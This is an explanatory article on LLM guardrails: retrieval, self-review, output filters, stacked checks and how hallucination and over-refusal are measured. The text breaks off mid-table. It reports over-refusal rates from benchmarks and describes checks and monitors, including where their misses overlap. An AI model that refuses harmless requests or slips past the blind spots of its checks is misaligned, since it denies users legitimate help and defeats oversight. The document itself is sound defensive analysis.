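# Guardrails and safe defaults for LLM applications: what retrieval, self-review and output filtering measurably achieve

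## What guardrails are and how their effect is measured

A guardrail is any measure that developers place around the large language model (LLM) in their software to prevent, catch or repair bad outputs. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. It produces false statements as fluently as true ones, and companies have been held responsible for wrong advice their chatbots gave customers. Some guardrails work before the model answers, for instance by giving it documents. Others check the answer afterwards or limit what the software can do with it.

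Most people use models through applications. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three core components of an agent: the model, the tools (outside functions that the model can call, for example to look up a booking or send a payment) and the instructions. Developers usually write the instructions into a system prompt, which the application puts before every conversation. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service assistants, the system prompt is a short instruction to act as a customer service agent, be helpful and always follow the company's policy, which comes after it. Many applications also search a store of documents, and their users may be vague, mistaken or hostile.

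### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a guest cancels a two-night hotel stay, at €180 a night, thirty hours before arrival and asks the hotel chain's booking assistant how much she will get back. Under the chain's current policy, cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival, and guests who cancel later are charged for the first night. The chain therefore owes her €180.

Her message first goes through an input guardrail. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, this check can allow, alter or reject the message, according to the company's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*. It might, for example, mask a card number that the guest typed in. Input guardrails are meant to stop off-topic requests, abuse and prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines as untrusted text that enters the system and is meant to override its instructions.

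The application then searches the chain's files and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, along with the guest's booking record. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is meant to keep the model from relying on general knowledge of how hotels handle refunds. Developers can also add a check on the passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes one in an assistant for railway engineers. The software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rejects the question if its average similarity to the passages falls below 0.3. It later compares the finished answer with the passages, using a threshold of 0.5. Checks like these can catch passages on the wrong subject, but they are unlikely to catch last year's refund policy, because it resembles the question about as closely as this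 year's does.

Suppose the search found the right policy, but the model then generates a draft that reads: "You cancelled more than a day ahead, so you will receive a full refund of €360 within five working days." The system prompt may well have contained a safe default (a cautious setting that applies unless someone changes it). An example is an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages and to abstain (decline to answer) when they don't contain the answer, but models do not always follow such instructions.

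Review is the next chance to find the mistake. In self-review, the same model rereads and revises its draft with no new information. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as a document, a test result or another model's opinion. In a sample fact check from NVIDIA, a model is given the evidence and the draft and must answer yes or no to whether the evidence supports the draft, without using outside knowledge. Here the correct answer is "no", so the draft goes back for revision, and the new version promises €180.

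An output filter then checks the text for things that no guest should receive, such as abuse or another guest's address. The filter may be a simple rule or a guard model, which is a separate model, such as Llama Guard, that labels text as safe or unsafe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) defines an input guardrail as one that assesses only the user's query, and an output guardrail as one that assesses the answer in light of the query. The query matters because a reply such as "yes, that is fine" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question.

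The last step is release, which in this case means making a payment. OpenAI recommends that developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether anyone can undo the action, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating can trigger further checks or a hand-over to a person, and OpenAI lists large refunds as a case for human oversight. If the review had missed the error, an employee approving the payment might still have noticed that €360 was too much.

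Real applications rarely have all of these stages. Input and output checks are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. The stages also don't always run in sequence. By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs the checks while the model is working and stops the model if a check fails.

### Accuracy and safety

Guardrails serve two aims that are easy to confuse, accuracy and safety. An answer is accurate if it is true and its sources support it. Retrieval, review, fact checks and the instruction to abstain are meant to improve accuracy. Safety means that the answer does no harm through its content or what it discloses, and it is the aim of guard models, filters for personal data and checks for prompt injection. Permissions and human approval help with both aims because they limit the damage from any bad output.

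A guardrail can serve one aim well and do nothing for the other. A guard model that looks for hate speech will let through the promise of €360 because it isn't hateful, and a fact check will let through another guest's home address if the address is correct. The word "guardrails" doesn't always cover both aims either. *guardscope* (2026) reserves it for measures that screen inputs and outputs against content and safety policies, which would exclude retrieval.

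### Catching, missing and refusing

If a filter checks 1,000 draft answers, 100 of them bad, and flags 80 of the bad ones and 45 of the good ones, its catch rate, which researchers usually call recall, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its false alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Many papers instead report precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, which here is 80 out of 125, or 64%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) defines recall and precision this way. Precision drops when bad answers are rarer, even if the filter stays the same.

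None of these measures is much use alone. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety judgments, points out that a guard model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) argues against merging precision and recall into one score, because a false block wastes a reviewer's time, whereas a miss lets the violation through. The pattern-based filter it tested reached a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 on deliberately difficult examples. Its performance on ordinary traffic is not yet known.

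Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request or a filter blocks it. Researchers usually test for it with prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 such prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A language model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate. Abstention needs two measures of its own because declining is sometimes correct. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from documents, therefore reports false refusals and missed refusals separately.

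A change in any of these rates can be reported in absolute or relative terms, and the choice can make the same result look large or small. In *XSTest* (2023), a model from the French company Mistral fully refused 2 of 250 safe prompts, or 0.8%. It fully refused 9.6% when given a system prompt as a guardrail. The increase is twelvefold in relative terms and 8.8 percentage points, or 22 prompts, in absolute terms. A guardrail that cuts errors from 60% to 30% and one that cuts them from 2% to 1% both halve the error rate, but the first prevents bad answers for 30 users in every hundred and the second for one.

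### What counts as a hallucination, and out of what

The main error on the accuracy side is hallucination, a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates output that contradicts its source from output that adds something the source does not contain. In the hotel draft, the full refund contradicts the policy, and the "five working days" appear nowhere in it, though they may well be true. The survey also distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the real world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the text and instructions the model received. For example, an answer that repeats an outdated policy word for word is faithful but not factual.

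*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that is stricter about sources, treating hallucination purely as a lack of grounding, meaning support in a source. On its questions about law, medicine and research, a claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. Readers seldom notice when a real source fails to support a claim, because the reference itself looks fine.

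The error rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. Suppose the hotel assistant gives ten answers of ten claims each, and five of the hundred claims are false. The error rate per claim is 5%. The share of answers containing an error is 50% if the false claims are in five different answers, but only 10% if they are all in one.

Real systems show the same gap. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, scored eight legal question-answering systems both ways. Here are two of them, on 149 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation:

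| System | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Search by meaning (E5) with Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |

The GPT-5 system is about three times as reliable per claim, but the two systems are practically level per answer because GPT-5 wrote three times as much and so had more chances to make an error. Half of its 30 affected answers contained just one bad claim. These figures include claims that the source merely fails to support. Das and colleagues also give a strict rate that covers only contradicted claims, which is 10.7% of answers for the GPT-5 system. For some of the other systems, the strict rate is higher than the loose one. This could not happen if both measures used the same claims and labels, so subtracting one rate from the other would be unwise.

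Answer length can distort comparisons in other ways. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than sound ones. A guardrail that only shortens answers could therefore lower the hallucination rate per answer without making each claim more reliable. Very short answers can instead inflate the rate. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports a rate of 33.1% on one set of questions and attributes it to answers of two or three claims, where a small mismatch in units or in the year of the data affects a large part of the score. That may be right, but it is the developers' own explanation for their worst result.

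Finally, studies treat abstentions differently, so the same assistant can receive different hallucination rates. If an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 falsely and declines 20, false answers make up 20% of the total. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator for its broadest measure, which would raise the rate to 25%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of failures in which the model gave a confident wrong answer when it could have declined. That rate would be 50% if the 20 declined questions count as failures.

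### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about guardrails comes in several forms, each with its own limits. A probability argument works from assumed error rates, so it can show that a promised result is impossible at those rates, but not what the rates actually are. General proofs have a similar limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide what violates the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. As the paper acknowledges, this does not establish how often a guard errs in practice.

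An ablation runs the same system on the same questions with and without one component, so the difference in results can be attributed to that component. Fan and colleagues tested the model Claude Opus 4.5 this way and found a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. This result is specific to that model and those questions, which were deliberately hard.

A product audit puts test questions to a finished product. It measures what customers get with all the guardrails in place, but it usually cannot isolate the effect of each one. Das and colleagues cite an audit in which Magesh and colleagues found errors in the answers to about one in six queries put to legal research systems with retrieval.

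A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without a tool. This is the most direct way to measure whether a guardrail changes what people decide or how well they work. But trials are slow and expensive, and each covers only a few tasks and one version of a product, which its maker may since have replaced.

Operating records are the logs, complaints and incident reports of systems in use. They prove that a failure can happen to real users, but they seldom give a reliable failure rate, because they omit errors that nobody noticed and rarely include a comparison group.

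### When a language model does the scoring

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs. The judge makes mistakes, and they do not simply cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If half of all answers are correct, the measured accuracy is 60% (90% of the correct half plus 30% of the wrong half). If 90% are correct, it is 84%. This judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%.

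Judge errors also distort comparisons between guardrails. With this judge, a guardrail that raises true accuracy from 50% to 70% appears to raise it from 60% to 72%, so a gain of 20 points shrinks to 12. This assumes the judge's error rates are the same with and without the guardrail. A guardrail that also changes the style of the answers, for example by adding citations, might change those rates, and then some of the apparent gain could be false.

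Lee and colleagues use a correction that dates from 1978:

true accuracy = (reported score − share of wrong answers passed) ÷ (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

For the reported 72%, this gives (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%, the correct value. The two shares have to come from a sample that people have labelled. In one of the paper's cases, about 200 labelled answers were enough for an uncertainty interval less than ten percentage points wide.

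Many studies report only how often the judge agrees with people. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims. Their judge agreed with the students 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That is respectable, but it doesn't show what share of bad answers the judge catches. If 5% of answers are bad, a judge that passes every answer catches none of the bad ones but still agrees with people 95% of the time.

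*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a company's automatic quality gate with a full human reading of transcripts from its ordering assistant for food and drink brands. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The samples are small, and software generated the conversations. The totals also understate what the gate's automatic judge detected. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the company had never connected those notes to the gate.

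Some tests don't use a judge. *τ-Bench*, the customer-service test that *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examines, has software play the customer and then compares the final state of the database with the one correct outcome. It also searches the assistant's replies for the required information. In the hotel case, this would catch a payment of €360, but it would pass a reply that gave the right sum and added a false remark about delivery times.

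## What probability predicts about checks and filters

Simple formulas connect the rates defined above to the share of bad answers that reach users. The formulas follow mostly from the definitions of those rates, so they hold for any guardrail as long as the rates are accurate. Developers need further assumptions when they use the formulas to forecast the effect of a change, such as a better search or a second filter.

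### Retrieval

Retrieval divides questions into two groups, those for which the search found enough text to answer and the rest. Let s be the share in the first group, p₁ the model's accuracy on that group and p₀ its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₀

If the search finds enough text for s = 80% of questions, and the model answers p₁ = 95% of those correctly but only p₀ = 30% of the others, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82%. Each extra percentage point of s adds p₁ − p₀ = 0.65 points of accuracy, so raising s to 90% would bring accuracy to 88.5%. A perfect search would raise it only to 95%. Judging whether retrieval helped also requires the same model's accuracy without documents. If that was 60%, retrieval added 22 points, but if it was 85%, retrieval lowered accuracy by three points.

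The remaining 18% of questions get either a false answer or no answer. If the model never declined, all 18% would get a false answer. If it declined every question in the second group that it would otherwise get wrong, 14% of all questions would go unanswered and 4% would get a false answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, last year's refund policy would be sufficient in the hotel case, and the resulting mistakes would lower p₁ rather than s. A language model distinguished sufficient from insufficient text with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples, so developers can estimate s without reading every passage. The term p₀ is seldom zero, because models can answer some questions from their training and guess others correctly. The leading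 models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text.

The forecast of 88.5% depends on p₁ and p₀ staying the same when the search improves, and they may not. The questions that a better search newly covers are probably harder than average, for instance because the answer is spread over several documents, so the model might get fewer than 95% of them right.

### Checks on finished answers

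Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A check with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate stops 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. It passes 895 answers, of which 40 are wrong, so the error rate among released answers falls from 10% to 4.5%. In general, with e for the error rate before the check, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate,

error rate after the check = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

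The check catches 60% of the errors but lowers the error rate by only 55%, because it also removes some right answers from the total. Users now receive 855 right answers instead of 900. Whether they are better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

A check can do net harm when giving no answer is as bad as giving a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a software agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of bugs with a single attempt at each. Adding a language model that rejected any fix it scored below 0.5 reduced the share to 25.1%. The model rejected good fixes, and the agent had no second attempt.

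### Trying again after a rejection

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a check by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right (precision) minus the model's original accuracy. In the example, 855 of 895 accepted answers are right, or 95.5%, so the verifier gain is 5.5 percentage points.

That figure leaves out the 105 rejected answers. Users get the full gain only if the model can replace each rejected answer with a new draft, as many times as it takes for the check to accept one. Iyengar gives a formula for a limited number of attempts, N, that counts a question as a failure if the check accepts nothing:

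accuracy after N attempts = P × [1 − (1 − A)^N]

P is the share of accepted answers that are correct (95.5%), and A is the share of drafts that the check accepts (89.5%). Accuracy is 85.5% with one attempt, 94.5% with two and 95.4% with three. More attempts make the check more likely to accept at least one draft, but they cannot raise accuracy above P.

The calculation also assumes that every draft has an independent 90% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the model always gets the same 900 questions right and the same 100 wrong, and that the check evaluates each draft independently. Since the check lets through 40% of wrong drafts, repeated attempts will eventually release a wrong answer to each of those 100 questions. Accuracy is then 90%, the same as without the check, even though the calculated verifier gain is still 5.5 points.

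Real models fall between these extremes. Iyengar reports that the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from one mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Drawing some of the attempts from a second model, Gemma-7B, added 1.6 points. It would have added 5 if the two models' failures were independent.

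Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by pairing 12 models in every combination of answerer and checker, with up to ten attempts per question. Predicted and actual gains correlated more strongly at ten attempts than at three, which is consistent with verifier gain describing unlimited attempts. The correlation shows that verifier gain is useful for ranking pairs of models, but not that users will get a gain of the predicted size.

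### Revising an answer

A reviewer that rewrites answers can repair wrong ones and spoil right ones:

new accuracy = old accuracy + share turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong

Both shares are out of all answers, so the same reviewer can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Take a reviewer that repairs 30% of the wrong answers it sees and spoils 2% of the right ones:

| Accuracy before review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after review |
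|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.0 points | 1.2 points | 70.8% |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | 91.2% |
| 98% | 0.6 points | 2.0 points | 96.6% |

At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer improves accuracy only if it repairs wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 98% accuracy the factor is 49, so a reviewer that spoils 2% of right answers would have to repair more than 98% of wrong ones. To tell whether a review step that "fixes 30% of errors" is worth having, one also needs to know the accuracy before review and how often the step spoils right answers.

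### Rare harms and false alarms

Harmful requests are usually much rarer than wrong answers, so even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

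This is the base-rate effect, and people who overlook it commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. It follows from Bayes' theorem:

share of flags that are correct = b × c ÷ [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are harmful. The same filter looks very different as b changes:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
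|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 8% | 89% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A test set in which half the prompts are harmful can thus make a filter look far more precise than it will be in use. To avoid this, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models, reports precision at a base rate of 8%, its estimate of the malicious share of real queries. According to the paper, this is only a stand-in for how often models themselves behave badly. A hotel-booking application might see a much lower rate.

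Axelsson (1999) described the same problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small computer network that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of the break-in events would lower that share to about 58%, so the false alarm rate affects the share far more than the catch rate does. Likewise, raising the content filter's catch rate from 95% to 100% leaves the share of correct flags at about 9%, while cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 49%.

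A filter whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth running, since it lets 99% of harmless requests through. Its usefulness depends on what the application does with a flag. Blocking 999 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones may be unacceptable, but sending all 1,094 to a slower second check may be fine. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones. Nine in ten of the final flags are correct, and the overall catch rate drops from 95% to 90%.

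### Layers that fail together

Developers more often stack checks so that any one of them can block an output. A bad output then reaches the user only if every check misses it. For two checks,

joint miss rate = miss rate of the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what got past the first, so together they miss 1%. If the second instead misses 60% of what got past the first, together they miss 6%. Each check alone misses 10% in both cases, so testing the checks separately cannot distinguish the two cases.

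The gap widens as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Measured failure rates can fall between these two extremes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports two language-model checks that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Both checks missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if they failed independently.

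Two stacked checks with independent 5% false alarm rates together block 9.75% of good outputs, but only 5% if their false alarms coincide completely. The worst second check to add is therefore one that misses the same bad outputs as the first but raises false alarms on different good ones, because it blocks many more good outputs and catches few additional bad ones.

Two checks that share no code can still have overlapping misses if some bad outputs are harder to spot than others. Suppose each check misses 2.5% of the easy cases, which make up 90% of bad outputs, and 77.5% of the hard ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 6.1% of bad outputs get past both checks, and nearly all of these are hard cases.

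Some errors may be invisible to a whole family of checks. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models these errors as a shared blind spot, where no critic can detect them. If the blind spot covers 5% of errors and each critic independently misses 10% of the rest, one critic misses 14.5%, two miss 6.0%, three miss 5.1%, and a hundred still miss about 5%. After the second or third critic, the money is better spent on a different kind of check.

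Some software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, in the hope that they would rarely fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. According to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, they ran a million tests on each of 27 versions and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved.

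*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree with each other when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. The most accurate checker may therefore share the most errors with the model it checks. The overlap is likely to be greatest when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that the odds of a mistaken self-check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. As a rough illustration, at that ratio, a model that wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers would accept about 75% of its wrong ones.

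A majority vote among several judges helps only if most of them would reject the bad answer. If three judges each independently have a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, the majority accepts it 22% of the time, but if each has a 70% chance, the majority accepts it 78% of the time. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking nine votes instead of one changed the final success rate on those problems by no more than 0.3 points. On a set of difficult science questions, the extra votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

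Very low joint miss rates are also hard to confirm by testing. If a stack stops all n bad outputs in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of one in 10 billion would take some 30 billion bad outputs. Butler and Finelli made the same point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at extremely low failure rates.

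### The rates behind the formulas

All of these formulas require measured inputs. For retrieval, these are s, p₁, p₀ and the model's accuracy without documents. For a check, they are its catch rate, its false alarm rate and the share of bad cases in real traffic, and for a reviewer, its rates of repair and damage. For a stack, someone has to run all the layers on the same bad outputs and count how many get past every layer. Retries also require measuring how often a new draft succeeds on a question the model has already got wrong.

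These rates depend on the text being checked as well as on the guardrail. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 on four collections of model replies. It missed 46.0% of the unsafe replies in one collection and 3.7% in another, while its false alarm rate ranged from 3.5% to 35.3%. The collection with the lowest miss rate also had the highest false alarm rate.

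A checker's error rates also depend on which model produces the answers. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), one method of estimating these rates underestimated wrong acceptances for all eight configurations of Qwen models. For Llama-3-8B, it got wrong acceptances about right but underestimated the rate of wrong rejections by about 53 percentage points. Stronger models can also make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar reports that a standard set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

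Upgrading to a more accurate model can therefore have little effect on how many errors reach users. Suppose the developers in the earlier example switch to a model that makes 50 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 100, but their check catches only 20% of errors instead of 60% because the remaining ones are subtler. Forty wrong answers still get through, and the error rate among released answers falls only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

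## Retrieval: the same models with and without source documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020. RAG supplies a model with documents to supplement its own knowledge, which ends when its training does and is thin on obscure subjects. Ablations mostly show large gains from retrieval, but it also causes some errors that the model would not have made alone.

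### How retrieval works and where it fails

Before anyone asks a question, developers split their documents into passages, often called chunks, of perhaps a few hundred words each. A badly placed split can separate a rule from its exception. If the hotel chain's 48-hour deadline and its charge for later cancellations end up in different passages, a search might return only the deadline, and the model would have to guess the charge.

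Next, an embedding model converts the passages into lists of numbers. When a question arrives, the software looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. BM25, a common keyword search method, instead ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding exact names and booking codes, but it can miss a passage that says "cancellation charge" when the guest asked what she would "get back". Both kinds of search depend on how the user phrased the question, and in *SoK*, a survey of RAG systems, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that users often leave out details the search needs.

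Many applications then rerank the results. A slower model reads the question together with each of the top passages, say 50, and sorts the passages by estimated usefulness. Reranking can push a good passage down the list, and it can't recover one the search missed.

The application now assembles the prompt from the question, the best passages and an instruction to answer only from them. The prompt needs enough passages to include the evidence, but with too many the model may miss it, because models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Liu and colleagues call this effect "lost in the middle".

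Finally, the model writes its answer and cites passages as sources. It generates these citations like any other text, so they can be wrong. A citation can also be right by accident, when the passage supports the answer but the model didn't rely on it. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) cites a finding by Wallat and colleagues that in up to 57% of citations, the model had not really relied on the document it named.

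In this basic design, the search runs once, before the model starts working on the question. This is a problem for questions such as where a film's director was born, because the system must identify the director before it can search for the birthplace. In newer systems, which Mishra and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model writes its own queries and determines from the results whether to search again. This can make up for a poor first search, but an early mistake can also misdirect later searches, and each round takes more time and money.

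### Short factual questions

Jain and Vedam tested Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one article. The model answered 22% correctly without any passages and 58% correctly when given five passages chosen by keyword search.

The test makes retrieval easy. Each question comes with a small, fixed set of candidate paragraphs that includes the ones needed, so the search doesn't have to find them among millions of documents. Even so, 42% of the answers with retrieval were wrong.

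The model also stated fairly high confidence when it had no documents. Jain and Vedam recorded the gap between its stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, scored 0 for wrong and 1 for right. Without retrieval, the average gap was 0.676. The 22% of answers that were right can account for at most 0.22 of this, even if the model gave them zero confidence. The 78% that were wrong must therefore account for at least 0.456, which means the model's average confidence in them was at least 0.58.

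Larger models with web search do much better on simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have one short, indisputable answer. About 3% of the test's answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests models' factual accuracy from memory and, separately, with web search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6% and 73.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the effect of search. However, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three models was 46 points from memory and only 11 with search, possibly because a model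 that can search depends less on the facts it has memorised.

### HalluHard and long answers with citations

More applications produce explanations several paragraphs long than one-line facts. *HalluHard*, published by Fan and colleagues in February 2026, tests these longer answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model writes two follow-up questions based on the answers, so every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source inline for each factual claim.

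An LLM judge then checks the claims. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims per answer, which gives up to 1,500 claims per domain. For each claim, the judge runs up to five rounds of web search, opens the cited pages and PDF files, and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. The claim passes only if the judge finds that the reference is correct and that the source supports the claim.

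The judge evaluates programming answers differently because code rarely cites anything. It checks the whole answer for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist, and counts the answer as hallucinated if it finds even one.

The two students who labelled claims by hand needed about ten hours for ten answers, which is why the study used a judge. The judge's verdicts matched the students' labels 87.9% of the time on content, as noted earlier, and 97.0% of the time on references. Another person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal questions and agreed with 86% of those on content and 94% of those on references.

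These are the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
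| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but cut it by only 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The average is odd because it combines a rate per claim in three domains with a rate per answer in the fourth. In the three citation domains alone, search lowered the rate from 71.5% to 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

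The 84% hallucination rate includes claims that were not false, because the judge fails any claim that its source supports only in part and any reference with a wrong detail. It rejected one reference for giving the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The comparison also favours search, because a model without it has to cite from memory, often down to the page number, which few developers would require. Some of the gain therefore comes from simply being able to look up a reference.

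The rate rose in two cases, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases. Neither increase is good evidence of harm, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of five points with 600 programming answers in each condition, and of more than three points with about 1,500 legal claims. Changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort had a bigger effect on the legal cases, where its rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The safer conclusion is that search brought no measurable benefit in these two cases. That is still disappointing for legal work, where commercial research products with their own databases also make errors.

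Hallucination rates in the three citation domains tended to rise from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history, which is part of the model's input for each answer. On research questions without search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Even if an application supplies good documents for the third question, its prompt may still contain an incorrect reference from the first answer.

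Both models came out in late 2025 and now have successors. Newer models may well start from lower rates, as GPT-5.2 did, averaging 58.8% without search or extended reasoning, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. How much the successors gain from search is hard to predict from these results, because the two models in the table gained very different amounts.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

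Search prevents most made-up references. On research questions, the share of claims with an incorrect reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Fan and colleagues also report how often the source failed to support the claim. For GPT-5.2-thinking this rate fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. That is a drop of 22 points, about the same as for incorrect references, although it is much smaller in relative terms (30% compared with 77%). But the two rates overlap heavily, because the judge's instructions treat a claim as unsupported whenever its reference is incorrect. Subtracting the incorrect references from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

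| Model, research questions | Incorrect reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
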